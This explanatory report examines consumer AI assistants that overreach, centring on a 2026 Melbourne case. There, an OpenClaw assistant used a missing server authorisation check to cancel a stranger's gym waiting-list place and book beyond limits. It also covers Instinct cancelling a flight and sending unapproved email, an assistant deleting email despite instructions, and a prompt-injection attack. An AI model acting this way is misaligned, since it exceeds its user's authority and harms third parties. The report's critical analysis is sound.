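# Consumer AI assistants that act beyond their users' instructions: booking limits, access rules and responsibility

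## How a personal AI assistant acts on a website

A personal AI assistant is a consumer product that carries out tasks for a person by operating websites, apps and accounts. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight from Montreal to Boston to show how this differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can suggest options and rough durations, while an assistant can buy the ticket and put the booking details in the user's inbox. To do this, the assistant needs the user's logins, often a payment card, and permission to take many small steps that the user never watches.

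An assistant sometimes takes steps that nobody asked for. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, issued a public notice about a news report that an assistant had bypassed a gym's booking limit and removed another customer from a waiting list.

### The products in use

The best-known assistant of this kind is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built in November 2025 to organise his own digital life. According to AFP's *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media* (2026), the AI company Anthropic objected that an earlier name, Clawdbot, was too close to that of its own assistant, Claude, and Steinberger changed it to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. The assistant spread in late January and early February 2026, passing 150,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) within days on GitHub, the site where programmers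 share code.

OpenClaw is an agent framework, which is software that connects a model (the trained AI system that decides what to do next) to tools, accounts and memory. In Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (2026), researcher Hassan Asghar attributes its success to convenience. Skilled users could already wire a model into their own programs, but most people lacked the time or expertise. With OpenClaw they could install one program, pick a model and send it instructions through WhatsApp or Slack. OpenClaw began as a weekend project, and security was secondary. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with simpler installation and a rebuilt browser app. Rudolph's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026) counts 933 contributors to that version. The project was still adding features in October, according to the release notes in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

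OpenClaw competes with assistants from large AI companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Google's Gemini Agent and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which works inside the user's browser. It also competes with other open-source frameworks that people can run themselves, such as Hermes.

Many of these products now start work without a message from the user. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a resurgence of such assistants and credits it to cheaper models with better judgement about when to check in with the user. This is a seller's view of its own product, but the fall in cost is measurable. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

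### The parts and the loop

A model by itself only produces output, mostly text. The framework turns some of that text into actions through tools such as a browser, an email account, a calendar or the computer's command line. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also lists external data, memory and planning routines as parts of such a system.

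What an assistant can do depends a good deal on how someone assembles these parts, not only on the model. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, put the same model into four open-source frameworks and got what he calls four completely different agents.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) divides OpenClaw into five components. A gateway manages messages between the user's chat apps and the rest of the system, a runtime operates the model, and a tool layer connects to outside resources. Skills are instructions for particular jobs, and stored sessions keep a record of what happened earlier. For memory, OpenClaw loads two text files into the model's input at startup, one containing the assistant's personality and behaviour guidelines and the other containing what it has learned. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw also stores passwords and access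 tokens in unencrypted files.

An assistant needs those stored logins to make bookings. When it uses them, the gym or airline sees the user's account, just as it would if the user were operating it. The assistant's access can be very wide. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw as running on its owner's machine with full system access, connected to email and financial platforms, though a user can choose to grant less.

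The assistant works in a loop. As *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes it, the model reads its context window (all the text available to it at that moment) and emits a tool call. The framework executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model reads again. Suppose a user types "get me into Tuesday's spin class". The model's first call opens the gym's website. The page shows a login form, so the next call fills in the stored password. The timetable then appears, and the model picks out Tuesday. The loop continues until the model judges the job finished or gives up.

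Lù and colleagues write this down as a formula. At step *t* the assistant chooses an action *a*ₜ according to a policy

π(*a*ₜ | *i*, *o*ₜ, earlier actions and observations)

where *i* is the user's intent in ordinary language and *o*ₜ is what the assistant currently observes, such as a screenshot or the text of a page. The policy π gives the probability of each possible action in that situation.

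The user's wishes enter through *i*, which is often one sentence that the user typed before knowing what the website would show. If something unexpected turns up, such as a full class or a fee, the model has to work out what that sentence covers unless the user steps in again. The gym's rules have no symbol of their own, so they affect the choice only if they appear in something the assistant observes or if training has made the model cautious about such things.

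An assistant can also act when nobody is watching. Anthropic describes an always-on assistant as inactive most of the time. An event such as a timer or an incoming notification starts a run, in which the assistant does its work, saves a note of what happened and stops again. An assistant monitoring a waiting list could therefore act at 3 a.m. on a request from the previous week.

### Clicking through pages and calling the API

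There are two routes by which an assistant can get something done on a website.

A personal AI assistant can operate a web page as a person would, by clicking buttons and filling in boxes. To do this, its model works from screenshots, the page's underlying code, or both. A screenshot doesn't show the contents of a closed menu. The code can run to more than a million tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads. At the mid-2025 prices that Lù and colleagues used, a single 20-step task on pages that long could cost about $40.

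An assistant can also use an API, an interface that lets software send requests directly to a service instead of going through its web pages. Some services publish an API for outside programmers, but it often supports only part of a task. A travel site may provide flights and prices through its API but offer seat selection, baggage and refunds only on its web pages (*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, 2026).

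But the page usually relies on an internal API that the service built for its own use. When a customer presses "Book", the page sends a request to this API. Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) claim in *Internal APIs Are All You Need* that every modern website has one. Across the 94 sites they tested, direct requests to internal APIs took 950 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,404 for an automated browser. However, Tham's company makes the tool they tested, the tasks only looked up information, and the tool had already learned the sites' internal requests. Even so, the speed gives developers a reason to build assistants that use internal APIs.

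Clicking on a page sometimes works better than making API calls. In the office software tests in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), one task took two clicks on the page, but none of the assistants restricted to API calls worked out how to do it.

Software can find a website's internal API without breaking into the site. Tham and colleagues' tool opens a site in Chrome, records the traffic between page and server, and works out the requests from the recording. According to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), OpenClaw controls its own copy of Chrome through the browser's developer interface. Programmers routinely use the same interface to inspect a page's traffic.

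A limit that customers see on the page may not exist on the server. For example, suppose a gym lets members book up to 14 days ahead. On 5 December, its date picker offers nothing later than 19 December. The page's code sets a minimum and a maximum date, and the member's browser greys out every date outside that range. When the member chooses 12 December and presses the button, the browser sends the server a short message with the account, the class and the date.

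The message does not contain the 14-day limit, so software can send the same message, validly formatted, with 12 February as the date. The server will refuse the booking if the programmer also told it to compare the date with today's, but it will book the class if the programmer relied on the date picker to enforce the limit.

Web developers have long known not to rely on checks in the browser. MDN's *&lt;input type="date"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a standard reference page, warns that these checks are "not a substitute for validating on the server", since anyone can bypass the page and submit data directly. A gym could ignore this warning with little risk when people made their own bookings, because very few would write a server request by hand to get into a class, but an AI assistant might do so as a routine step in booking one.

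An assistant that goes straight to the API may never load the date picker, so it could exceed the 14-day limit without ever receiving that information. Another assistant might read the limit on the page, fail to book February there, and send the request through the API anyway. The server receives the same message in both cases. Lù and colleagues raise a related worry that, because developers expected only browsers to use internal APIs, an assistant with a sufficiently powerful access key can skip safeguards such as password prompts and two-factor authentication.

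### Three questions about one booking

A booking involves the assistant, the user it acts for, and the service, which is the business whose system it uses. It often also involves third parties, such as other customers on a waiting list. They gave the assistant no instructions and probably do not know it exists, but one of them may lose a place if the assistant gets one.

Three separate questions arise about anything the assistant does here:

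1. What did the user ask for? The set of actions that a request authorises is its scope.
2. What does the service allow? Its access rules limit who may use it, how, and how much. Software may enforce them, or they may exist only in writing.
3. What will the software accept? This depends on the checks that somebody actually programmed. One of them is the authorisation check, by which a server decides whether the account making a request may perform that action.

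The answers can differ in almost any combination. For example, a gym could have a 14-day booking limit but a server that checks neither the date of a booking nor whether members are cancelling their own bookings.

| What the assistant does | Did the user ask for it? | Does the gym allow it? | Does the server accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books Tuesday's class, as told | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Books a class ten weeks away, on the user's explicit order | Yes | No | Yes |
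| Books a second class that the user never mentioned | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels another member's place to free one | No | No | Yes |
| Tries to book an open class, but a bug rejects the form | Yes | Yes | No |

The server accepts four of the five actions, but three of those four are objectionable. At a gym like this, a successful request is very weak evidence that anyone wanted or permitted it.

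### What counts as overreach

Overreach is an action that an assistant takes in pursuit of the user's task but outside the scope of the user's request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) used the term "agentic overreach" in discussing the gym case. The definition depends on the user's request, so breaking the gym's rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for overreach. In the table, the ten-week booking breaks a rule but is not overreach, because the user ordered it. The extra class is overreach if the assistant added it to serve the user's fitness plan, even though the gym would have welcomed the business.

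The action must also advance the task, which separates overreach from a plain mistake. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. By his account in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), once he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Nobody had authorised the messages, but they don't seem to have advanced any task, so this looks like a malfunction. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, by contrast, an assistant told to maximise a system's running time switches off security updates because they cause restarts, and the running time does increase. The guidance classes this as specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats what the person who set it wanted.

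Misuse by the user differs from these cases because the user asks for the objectionable act. In an example from the same guidance, a malicious insider tells an assistant to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the assistant deletes the logs. The assistant has stayed within the request, so the fault lies with the insider and with whoever gave the assistant power over those files. A gym member who tells an assistant to remove a rival from the waiting list is misusing it in the same way on a smaller scale.

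In prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in material that the assistant will read. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same context window, and can mistake one for the other. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a January 2026 case involving Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers had set up an automated Claude session to sort incoming bug reports. An attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a certain package, then exploited several more weaknesses. As a result, OpenClaw was installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. These actions served the attacker, so they were not overreach, even though they went against what the users wanted.

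Some real incidents are hard to classify as error or overreach. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, described how OpenClaw had begun mass-deleting her email although she had told it to "confirm before acting". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The deletions were plainly outside the scope. They were an error if her instruction had dropped out of the text the model was reading, but overreach if the instruction was still there and the assistant went ahead anyway to clear the inbox.

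A service's records rarely show why an assistant took a particular action. They show a valid login and a well-formed request, which look the same whether the assistant made a mistake, exceeded its instructions, followed a bad instruction from its user, or followed one planted in something it read. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the user's exact words, what the assistant read, and the steps it took before making the request.

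## The Melbourne gym booking of 2026

On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, published the story of a man it called Andrew and his assistant's booking at a Melbourne gym. It also published messages in which the assistant told Andrew what it had done. The published record does not include the requests that reached the gym's booking system or the system's replies, so everything publicly known about the assistant's actions comes from Andrew's side.

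### From the request to the disclosure email

Andrew worked for an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses. Earlier in the year he had started experimenting with OpenClaw, using Anthropic's Claude as the model. He told the ABC that he had been sitting on his couch thinking what a chore it was to book his morning workouts. The classes were popular, and he asked the assistant to get him into one.

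This first booking succeeded, according to Gupta (2026) in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*. Within minutes, the assistant reported that it had found a way to book Andrew into classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit, according to the ABC, as quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild*.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The press reports paraphrase this request, so his exact wording is unclear. The wording matters because asking whether an assistant can do something gives it less authority to act than telling it to do it.

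The assistant replied that the booking API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation had gone through. It wrote that Andrew had "moved from #4 to #3 already".

Removing the first person from the list moved everyone else up by one, so the members in second and third place gained as much as Andrew did. News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) reports that he reached neither the top of the list nor the class. He still had two people ahead of him, so reaching the top by the same method would have taken two more cancellations. The word "already" might mean that more were to follow, but the assistant called the first one a test and there is no sign that it attempted another.

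Alarmed, Andrew told the assistant to undo the change, and it replied that it could not. The member removed from the waiting list would have to rejoin in person, at the back. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) gives the fullest extracts from the exchange.

The assistant then apologised and said that it would leave other people's places alone and in future use a "dry-run approach rather than a live call". In a dry run, software works out what a request would do without carrying it out. It is hard to see how that would have worked here, because unless the booking system offered a dry-run mode, an outsider could only find out for certain whether the server would accept a cancellation by sending one. A security tester would normally get round this by opening a second account and trying to cancel its booking from the first. The assistant could also have stopped and told Andrew that the only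 method it could see would mean a stranger losing their place.

Andrew then asked the assistant to draft a responsible disclosure email to the company's support desk. Such an email privately warns a software maker about a weakness in its product. He approved the message before it went out, according to Men's Fitness. Reed (2026), on the website El-Balad, adds that the email explained the vulnerability, suggested fixes, and compared the faulty operations with those that enforced authorisation correctly. Andrew had not had the chance to review the cancellation of a stranger's booking.

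### Why the removal worked and could not be reversed

The assistant had found two separate weaknesses. The first, according to it-daily's *Autonomous Hack Targets Gym Booking*, was that the booking window was apparently enforced only by the website and not by the API. This would be the date-picker problem again. The explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because neither the gym nor the software company has described how the system works.

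The second weakness was more serious. A booking window is the same for every member, but whether a cancellation is legitimate depends on who requests it. The server has to check that the reservation belongs to the account making the request. The software at Andrew's gym apparently skipped this check. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues weaknesses in web software, calls this flaw Broken Object Level Authorization, and the "object" in this case is a single reservation.

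PhoneArena and Men's Fitness report that the server checked permissions when an account created a reservation or joined a waiting list, and that only cancellation lacked the check. The flaw was therefore narrower than the assistant's phrase about "zero" checks might suggest. The table shows what this would mean for requests from Andrew's account.

| Operation | Does the server check the account's permission? | Request about Andrew's own place | Request about the first member's place |
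|---|---|---|---|
| Create a reservation | Yes | Accepted, if the class has room | Refused |
| Join the waiting list | Yes | Accepted, at the back | Refused |
| Cancel a reservation | No | Accepted | Accepted |

Only the bottom right-hand cell is faulty, and that fault allowed the assistant to remove the first member. Putting that person back required one of the other two operations. The server's checks on those worked, so Andrew's account could not perform them for somebody else and could not undo the removal.

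Even if the server had no checks, a new entry would not have fully repaired the damage, because it would have joined the back of the list. The gym's staff could presumably have restored the member's place by hand. The press reports mention an email to the software company but not anyone contacting the gym.

The booking system probably had another weakness that the reports do not discuss. Software normally needs an identifier, usually a number, to cancel a reservation. The assistant must have obtained the identifier for a stranger's entry, so either the system showed the waiting list to ordinary members or its numbers were easy to guess. One commenter on Schneier's article doubted the story because they thought a gym was very unlikely to expose its whole waiting list. This seems a weak reason for doubt, since a programmer who forgets to check who is cancelling a reservation could easily make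 a second mistake of the same kind.

Readers also argued about whether this was a hack. The assistant stole no password, and it sent the server a valid request from an account it had permission to use. In the discussion under Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, some blamed the programmers for putting the gym's rules in the web page, where anyone could bypass them. Another reader replied that walking into an unlocked house is still an offence if there are "keep out" signs. Both sides could accept the same technical facts, but they disagreed about whether a server's acceptance of a request amounts to permission. For the cancellation at least, it plainly did not, since no gym wants its members removing each other from waiting lists.

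### Differences between the reports

Most outlets worked from the ABC's article, so their disagreements usually reflect different readings of one text. The most visible disagreement is over how far ahead the assistant could book. The ABC wrote "months further in advance" than the gym allowed in its opening, which Slashdot reproduces, but "several weeks" in the passage that Schneier quotes.

Most later articles used only one of the two descriptions. Axios, Information Age and Android Authority reported months, while Cyber Daily and Jungco (2026), in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*, reported weeks. "Several weeks" is probably the safer figure because it comes from the detailed narrative rather than the summary at the top. A booking nine weeks ahead would fit both descriptions.

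It matters more whether the assistant made any of these early bookings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the assistant only offered Andrew the option, but Cyber Daily and PBS report that it booked him in. If it only made the offer, it had found a loophole and left the decision to him, whereas booking him in would mean it had broken one of the gym's rules before the waiting list came up.

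According to the ABC, the assistant said it had "discovered a way to book" early, which sounds more like an offer than a completed booking, though it could mean either. None of these reports gives the date of a class that was booked early for Andrew, so the waiting-list removal is better supported than the early booking.

Some of the other contradictions are easier to settle because the assistant's message is on record. According to the message, one person lost a place on the waiting list and Andrew moved up to third. Both it-daily and the headline of Reed's article instead put Andrew in first place. Tom's Hardware reports that the assistant removed someone from the class itself, and PhoneArena reports that it cancelled several people's reservations.

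The version of Claude involved is also somewhat uncertain. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that nobody had specified it. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the assistant's message on his blog the day the story appeared, names Opus 4.6. Reed gives the same version and notes that Anthropic released it in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April.

If that is right, the model involved was several versions behind those now on sale. Steinberger thought that the latest models from leading labs "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", and that any agent framework could have produced the same result. The first claim deserves some caution, because Anthropic disclosed that same summer that its models, including the newer Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

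### How far the account can be trusted

Andrew's job is the most obvious reason to doubt the story. News Radio KOTA describes him as his employer's head of AI. The company sells AI products, and a story about an assistant resourceful enough to hack a gym might help it sell them. According to Information Age, the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion of the case made this objection.

Andrew had also told the story in a blog post on 10 April 2026, four months before the ABC's report. He later deleted the post without saying why. Some readers of an archived copy thought a language model had drafted it, and one reported that Pangram, an AI-text detector, had classified it as AI-written. Another noticed that the post lacked some of the details in the ABC's version. When the BBC asked Andrew for an interview, he said he was unavailable.

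Some of these points are weaker than others. The use of AI to write the blog post is weak evidence that its contents are invented, particularly when the writer is an AI enthusiast who also had his assistant draft the disclosure email. He may have deleted the post and avoided interviews because the story was made up, or because he had realised that software under his control had tampered with a stranger's booking and that he might be held responsible.

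The missing details are harder to judge. The ABC could have obtained them by interviewing Andrew and reading his messages, but he could also have embellished the story over those four months.

The date of Andrew's post counts slightly in his favour. He published it in April, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in late July and August 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. He could hardly have invented his story for the attention that an Australian case was sure to get after those disclosures.

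The story also makes a poor advertisement, since the assistant gained Andrew one place on a waiting list, failed to get him into the class, and harmed a stranger without being able to repair the harm. The technical details are consistent too, because one would expect the undo to fail in a system that checked two operations and not the third. However, a head of AI or Claude would know enough to make that detail up.

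The messages are better evidence than Andrew's recollection, but they only show what the assistant wrote. A model can generate a false report that an action succeeded. Here, that would mean the assistant either misread the server's reply or made up both the cancellation and Andrew's new position. Andrew could have checked his position on the gym's page, though none of the reports mentions that he did. The server's log should settle the matter by showing which account cancelled the first member's reservation and when.

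So far nobody with access to that log has spoken. The ABC did not name the gym or the software company. The software company neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. Its reply suggests that the ABC had identified a real company and put the allegation to it. Anthropic did not respond to the ABC's request for comment.

The removed member has not spoken publicly either, and Gupta found no report of a formal complaint. The member may well not know that an AI assistant was involved. They would have seen only that their place on the waiting list was gone, and because the ABC did not name the gym, they would struggle to recognise themselves in the news.

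Wide coverage does not make the story more certain. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary with press articles attached, not a separate source. PBS later retold the story as fact and dated the incident to August, when the ABC published the story, although Andrew had described it in April.

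Something close to what Andrew described probably happened. The only evidence is his account and the messages he supplied, which make the case worth studying but don't establish every detail.

### The Signals Directorate's reading

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published its notice on 11 August, the day after the ABC's report. The notice cited that report and mentioned no investigation by the ASD, so it is an official interpretation of the story but does not confirm it.

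ASD treated the incident as an example of goal misalignment, specifically specification gaming. It also listed conditions that make such behaviour more likely: over-optimisation, ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries, and an assistant's ability to exploit weaknesses in software. The last three appear in Andrew's account. He asked a loosely worded question, the gym's booking limit was apparently enforced only on its web page, and the server accepted a cancellation that it should have refused.

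ASD described the removal as specification gaming, writing that it achieved the task in a way the user had not intended. That label fits best if any movement up the list counts as success. If the task was to put Andrew at the top of the list, the assistant failed, since he only reached third place. If the task was to find out whether he could move up, the assistant answered him by experimenting on a real person, which looks more like a reckless test than the use of a loophole in the goal.

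Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, gave Information Age a similar diagnosis, calling the case a "textbook alignment failure" in which the assistant had interpreted its goal literally. As the reports paraphrase it, however, Andrew's request was a question about what was possible, so a strictly literal assistant would have answered yes or no and left the waiting list alone.

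ASD also warned businesses that run online services that AI agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale. It recommended scanning software for weaknesses and using "appropriate authentication processes for users". Scanning could well have caught the gym's flaw, but stronger authentication would not have helped much. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and nothing in the reports suggests that the gym's system got this wrong. The assistant was using Andrew's account, apparently with his permission. The system did not check whether that account was authorised to cancel another member's class, and two-factor login would not have added that check.

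It is unclear whether the software company has fixed the flaw. Reed raised the question on 12 August, about four months after Andrew wrote about his disclosure email, and no one appears to have announced a patch, correction or independent confirmation since. Booking software of this kind usually serves many businesses, so if the flaw is still there, it may affect customers of many businesses besides Andrew's gym.

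## What a user's request authorises

Whether Andrew authorised the removal of the member in first place on the gym's waiting list depends on the scope of his request. The assistant in Melbourne had a working login for the gym's booking system, and Andrew had raised the subject of moving up the list, but neither fact shows that he authorised the removal.

An action is within the scope if a sensible assistant, knowing what this one knew when it acted, would conclude that the user wanted it done. This includes steps the user never mentioned. Wishes the user kept private don't count, so if someone types "book Tuesday's class" but means Wednesday's, the Tuesday booking is within the scope. The outcome doesn't count either, so an assistant that gambles with its user's money without permission has gone outside the scope even if it wins the bet.

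### Express and implied authority

Courts have long had to decide what a request authorises a human assistant to do. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised the US case law in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It is not legislation and has no force in Australia, but it is a carefully worked-out model of delegation. Under the Restatement, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done.

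Actual authority can be express or implied. Suppose a user types "book me into Tuesday's 6.30 class and pay with my saved card". The assistant has express authority to book and pay, because the user asked for both. It has implied authority to take other steps if they are, in the Restatement's phrase, "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Logging in is necessary to make the booking. Adding the class to the user's calendar is arguably incidental, because it commonly goes with making an appointment. The assistant has neither express nor implied authority to upgrade the user's membership, even if that would make future bookings easier.

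If the class is full, the assistant probably has implied authority to join the waiting list, since it is free to join and easy to leave. But some gyms automatically turn a waiting-list place into a booking and charge members who don't turn up. If the page mentions such a charge, the assistant should ask before joining. The same request can therefore authorise less as the assistant learns more.

Under the Restatement, whether an act is necessary depends on the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. People join waiting lists expecting to move up when others drop out, so if nobody does, the reasonable conclusion is that the user has to wait. This weakens the argument that the assistant in Melbourne needed to remove a member because its user could move up only if someone ahead left the list or the gym changed the order. The official commentary also warns agents against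 assuming authority for side acts with serious legal consequences for the principal, such as taking on debt, and tampering with a stranger's booking could well have such consequences.

Access to an account is also different from authority to use it. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, had connected her email to Instinct, a personal assistant then in private testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), Instinct sent an innocuous message from her account in August 2026 without checking with her. Connecting the account let Instinct send email, but she evidently expected to approve messages sent under her name. She said the episode broke her trust, and she disconnected her email. An assistant can overreach without causing harm, as Instinct seems to have done here.

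An agent's authority ends once the agent knows that the principal has withdrawn it. Another Instinct tester disconnected a Google account and found that the assistant could still summarise emails from it. SC World's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* attributes this to messages that Instinct had retained. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says instead that Instinct continued to access inboxes. Retained copies are the more likely explanation, because disconnecting the account should have ended access to the inbox.

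Someone who disconnects an email account presumably wants the assistant to stop using the emails too. But SC World also reports that Instinct's terms of service gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material. A company could similarly try to widen an assistant's scope with a clause in which every user authorises any action the assistant considers helpful, but there is reason to doubt that this would work well. *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a commentary on travel bots by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that terms telling travellers to check every detail are less convincing if the company markets the bot as hands-free. A sweeping authorisation would have a similar weakness in a product that people use by text message.

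### Where the comparison with a human assistant fails

The law does not treat software as an agent. The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) raises the same difficulty about Instinct, which is that agency law presupposes a person or a company with duties to the principal, and a model with a payment card is neither. The rules on actual authority still usefully describe what people mean when they hand a task to somebody else, but a court might not apply them to an assistant.

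They also depend on what the agent believed. A court can question a human assistant about that, but a model's beliefs are disputed. The nearest substitute is the text in the model's context, which the framework can record. In Andrew's case, the assistant's own message referred to "other people's reservations", so it had the information that the place belonged to somebody else.

The biggest difference is in what each assistant can do. A vague request to a human assistant is fairly safe because the human can do so little with it. An employee whose boss asked about moving up a waiting list would ring the gym's front desk and be told no, and one reader in the Slashdot discussion who made this comparison thought the matter would probably have ended there. Andrew's assistant could examine the booking system and send it a cancellation within minutes. People learned to make loose requests of helpers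 who could not do that, so a user who makes the same request of an AI should not be taken to have agreed to everything it can do.

A long-serving secretary also knows many things that nobody wrote down, such as which expenses the boss resents, which favours would embarrass them, and how the people at the gym will react. An AI assistant may have a file of notes about its user, but often has little else. This gives it a reason to interpret its authority more narrowly than a trusted secretary would. The drawback is that it would have to ask more questions, which people buy these products to avoid.

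### Questions and instructions

In September 2026, Direct Message News reported that a user had asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms on a flight, and that Instinct had cancelled the flight before showing what this would cost. The article links to a piece in *The Atlantic* from the same month for Instinct's general record, but its source for this incident is the user's own post on X, so the case rests on one person's account.

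Instinct could plausibly have cancelled the booking while looking for the refund terms. Airline websites often show the refund only after the customer has started to cancel, one step before the final button. An assistant checking the terms would therefore have a reason to start the process, and could then complete it by mistake. No published account establishes that Instinct did this. If it did, it acted when the user had only asked a question, as the assistant in Melbourne did when it was asked about the waiting list and changed it.

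A message phrased as a question can be an instruction, so an assistant cannot tell the two apart by grammar alone. "Can you book me a table for eight?" is plainly an instruction when someone sends it to a booking assistant. But a person who asks about cancellation terms usually wants to know them in order to decide whether to cancel, and an assistant that cancels takes that decision away from them.

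In doubtful cases the assistant can compare the cost of asking with the cost of a wrong guess. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action done now, *H* the loss if the assistant acts and the user did not want it, and *c* the cost of asking, which is mostly delay and annoyance. Asking costs *c* whatever the user wanted, so acting without asking makes sense only if

(1 − *p*)*H* < *c*

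*H* is close to zero in the salt example. But if a non-refundable ticket is worth $400 and answering one more message takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the assistant would have to be more than 99.75% sure that the user wanted to cancel before doing so. A request to look up the terms justifies far less confidence than that.

Asking has a greater downside if the user is asleep and the last place in a class is about to be taken. Even then, the formula only covers when the assistant should check with its user, and the user's approval cannot make up for a stranger's loss.

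In the other Instinct case, also from a user's post on X, a man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 after Instinct booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. Direct Message News calls the charge a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in the text. The case is hard to classify because the article does not give the man's request. If he had asked for suggestions, the assistant treated a question as an instruction, as with the flight. If he had never mentioned dinner, this looks more like a malfunction.

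A restaurant booking is riskier than it looks because it is usually free to make but can lead to a charge later if somebody cancels or fails to turn up. An assistant that assumed it could take any free step would miss this risk. Morgan Lewis suggests that for riskier purchases, particularly non-refundable ones, a travel bot should get the customer's explicit approval of the dates, total price and cancellation terms. The bot would then have express authority and would not have to infer it.

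Direct Message News includes no response to either case from Spear Street Technology, Instinct's developer. According to the AI Incident Database, the company had responded to the August complaints by saying that it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. The flight and restaurant cases became public after that statement, but without dates for the incidents, it is unclear whether the changes were in place when they happened.

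Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, later gave an interview, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). The article describes a firewall for incoming material and a gatekeeper for the assistant's own actions, which together block planted instructions and hallucinations. These might not have prevented the flight's cancellation, because the booking was real and nobody had planted an instruction. To stop it, the gatekeeper would have had to compare the cancellation with what the user asked for.

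The interview also suggests why Instinct might be quick to act. According to Huxiu, it is meant to finish tasks for people, not merely advise them. About half of the more than $1 billion a year that people spend through it goes to travel, so it must often receive questions from customers who haven't yet decided on a flight.

### The argument that the gym assistant did what it was told

One Slashdot reader dismissed the Melbourne story because, in their view, the assistant had done exactly what Andrew told it to do. He had not told it to respect normal practice, to use only the sign-up form, or to leave the gym's code alone. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

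1. Andrew gave the assistant the goal of moving up the waiting list.
2. He did not forbid it to remove another member.
3. An assistant may use any means that its user has not forbidden.
4. Therefore he authorised the removal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

**The goal.** Another Slashdot reader, relaying the original ABC article, wrote that Andrew "asked if it was possible" for the assistant to put him first. The headline of TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* (2026) turns this into a command, "move me to the top of the list". The difference affected how people judged him. A reader who thought Andrew had ordered the assistant to bump someone off the list compared him to a driver who chooses to speed. If he asked whether the move was possible, his goal was, strictly speaking, to find out. But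 he clearly wanted a better place, and many people would hear his question as a polite request, so the argument should not fail on this point alone.

As far as anyone knows, Andrew did not forbid the removal. To do so, he would have had to guess that the gym's server would let one member cancel another's reservation, a flaw the assistant discovered only after he had written his message. No user can write a complete list of prohibitions in advance, because the steps open to an assistant depend on what it finds on each website. Slashdot readers made the point with examples. Someone asked to make a Jehovah's Witness at the door go away is not entitled to shoot the visitor, and someone sent to pick a papaya should not need to be told not to cut down the forest.

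Graham Barlow, who wrote the TechRadar article, asked whether the AI is at fault if people don't define its boundaries properly, and resolved to add a safeguard to every prompt. This is sensible, because a general instruction such as "do not change anything that belongs to other people" takes a few seconds to write and covers many situations that a list would miss.

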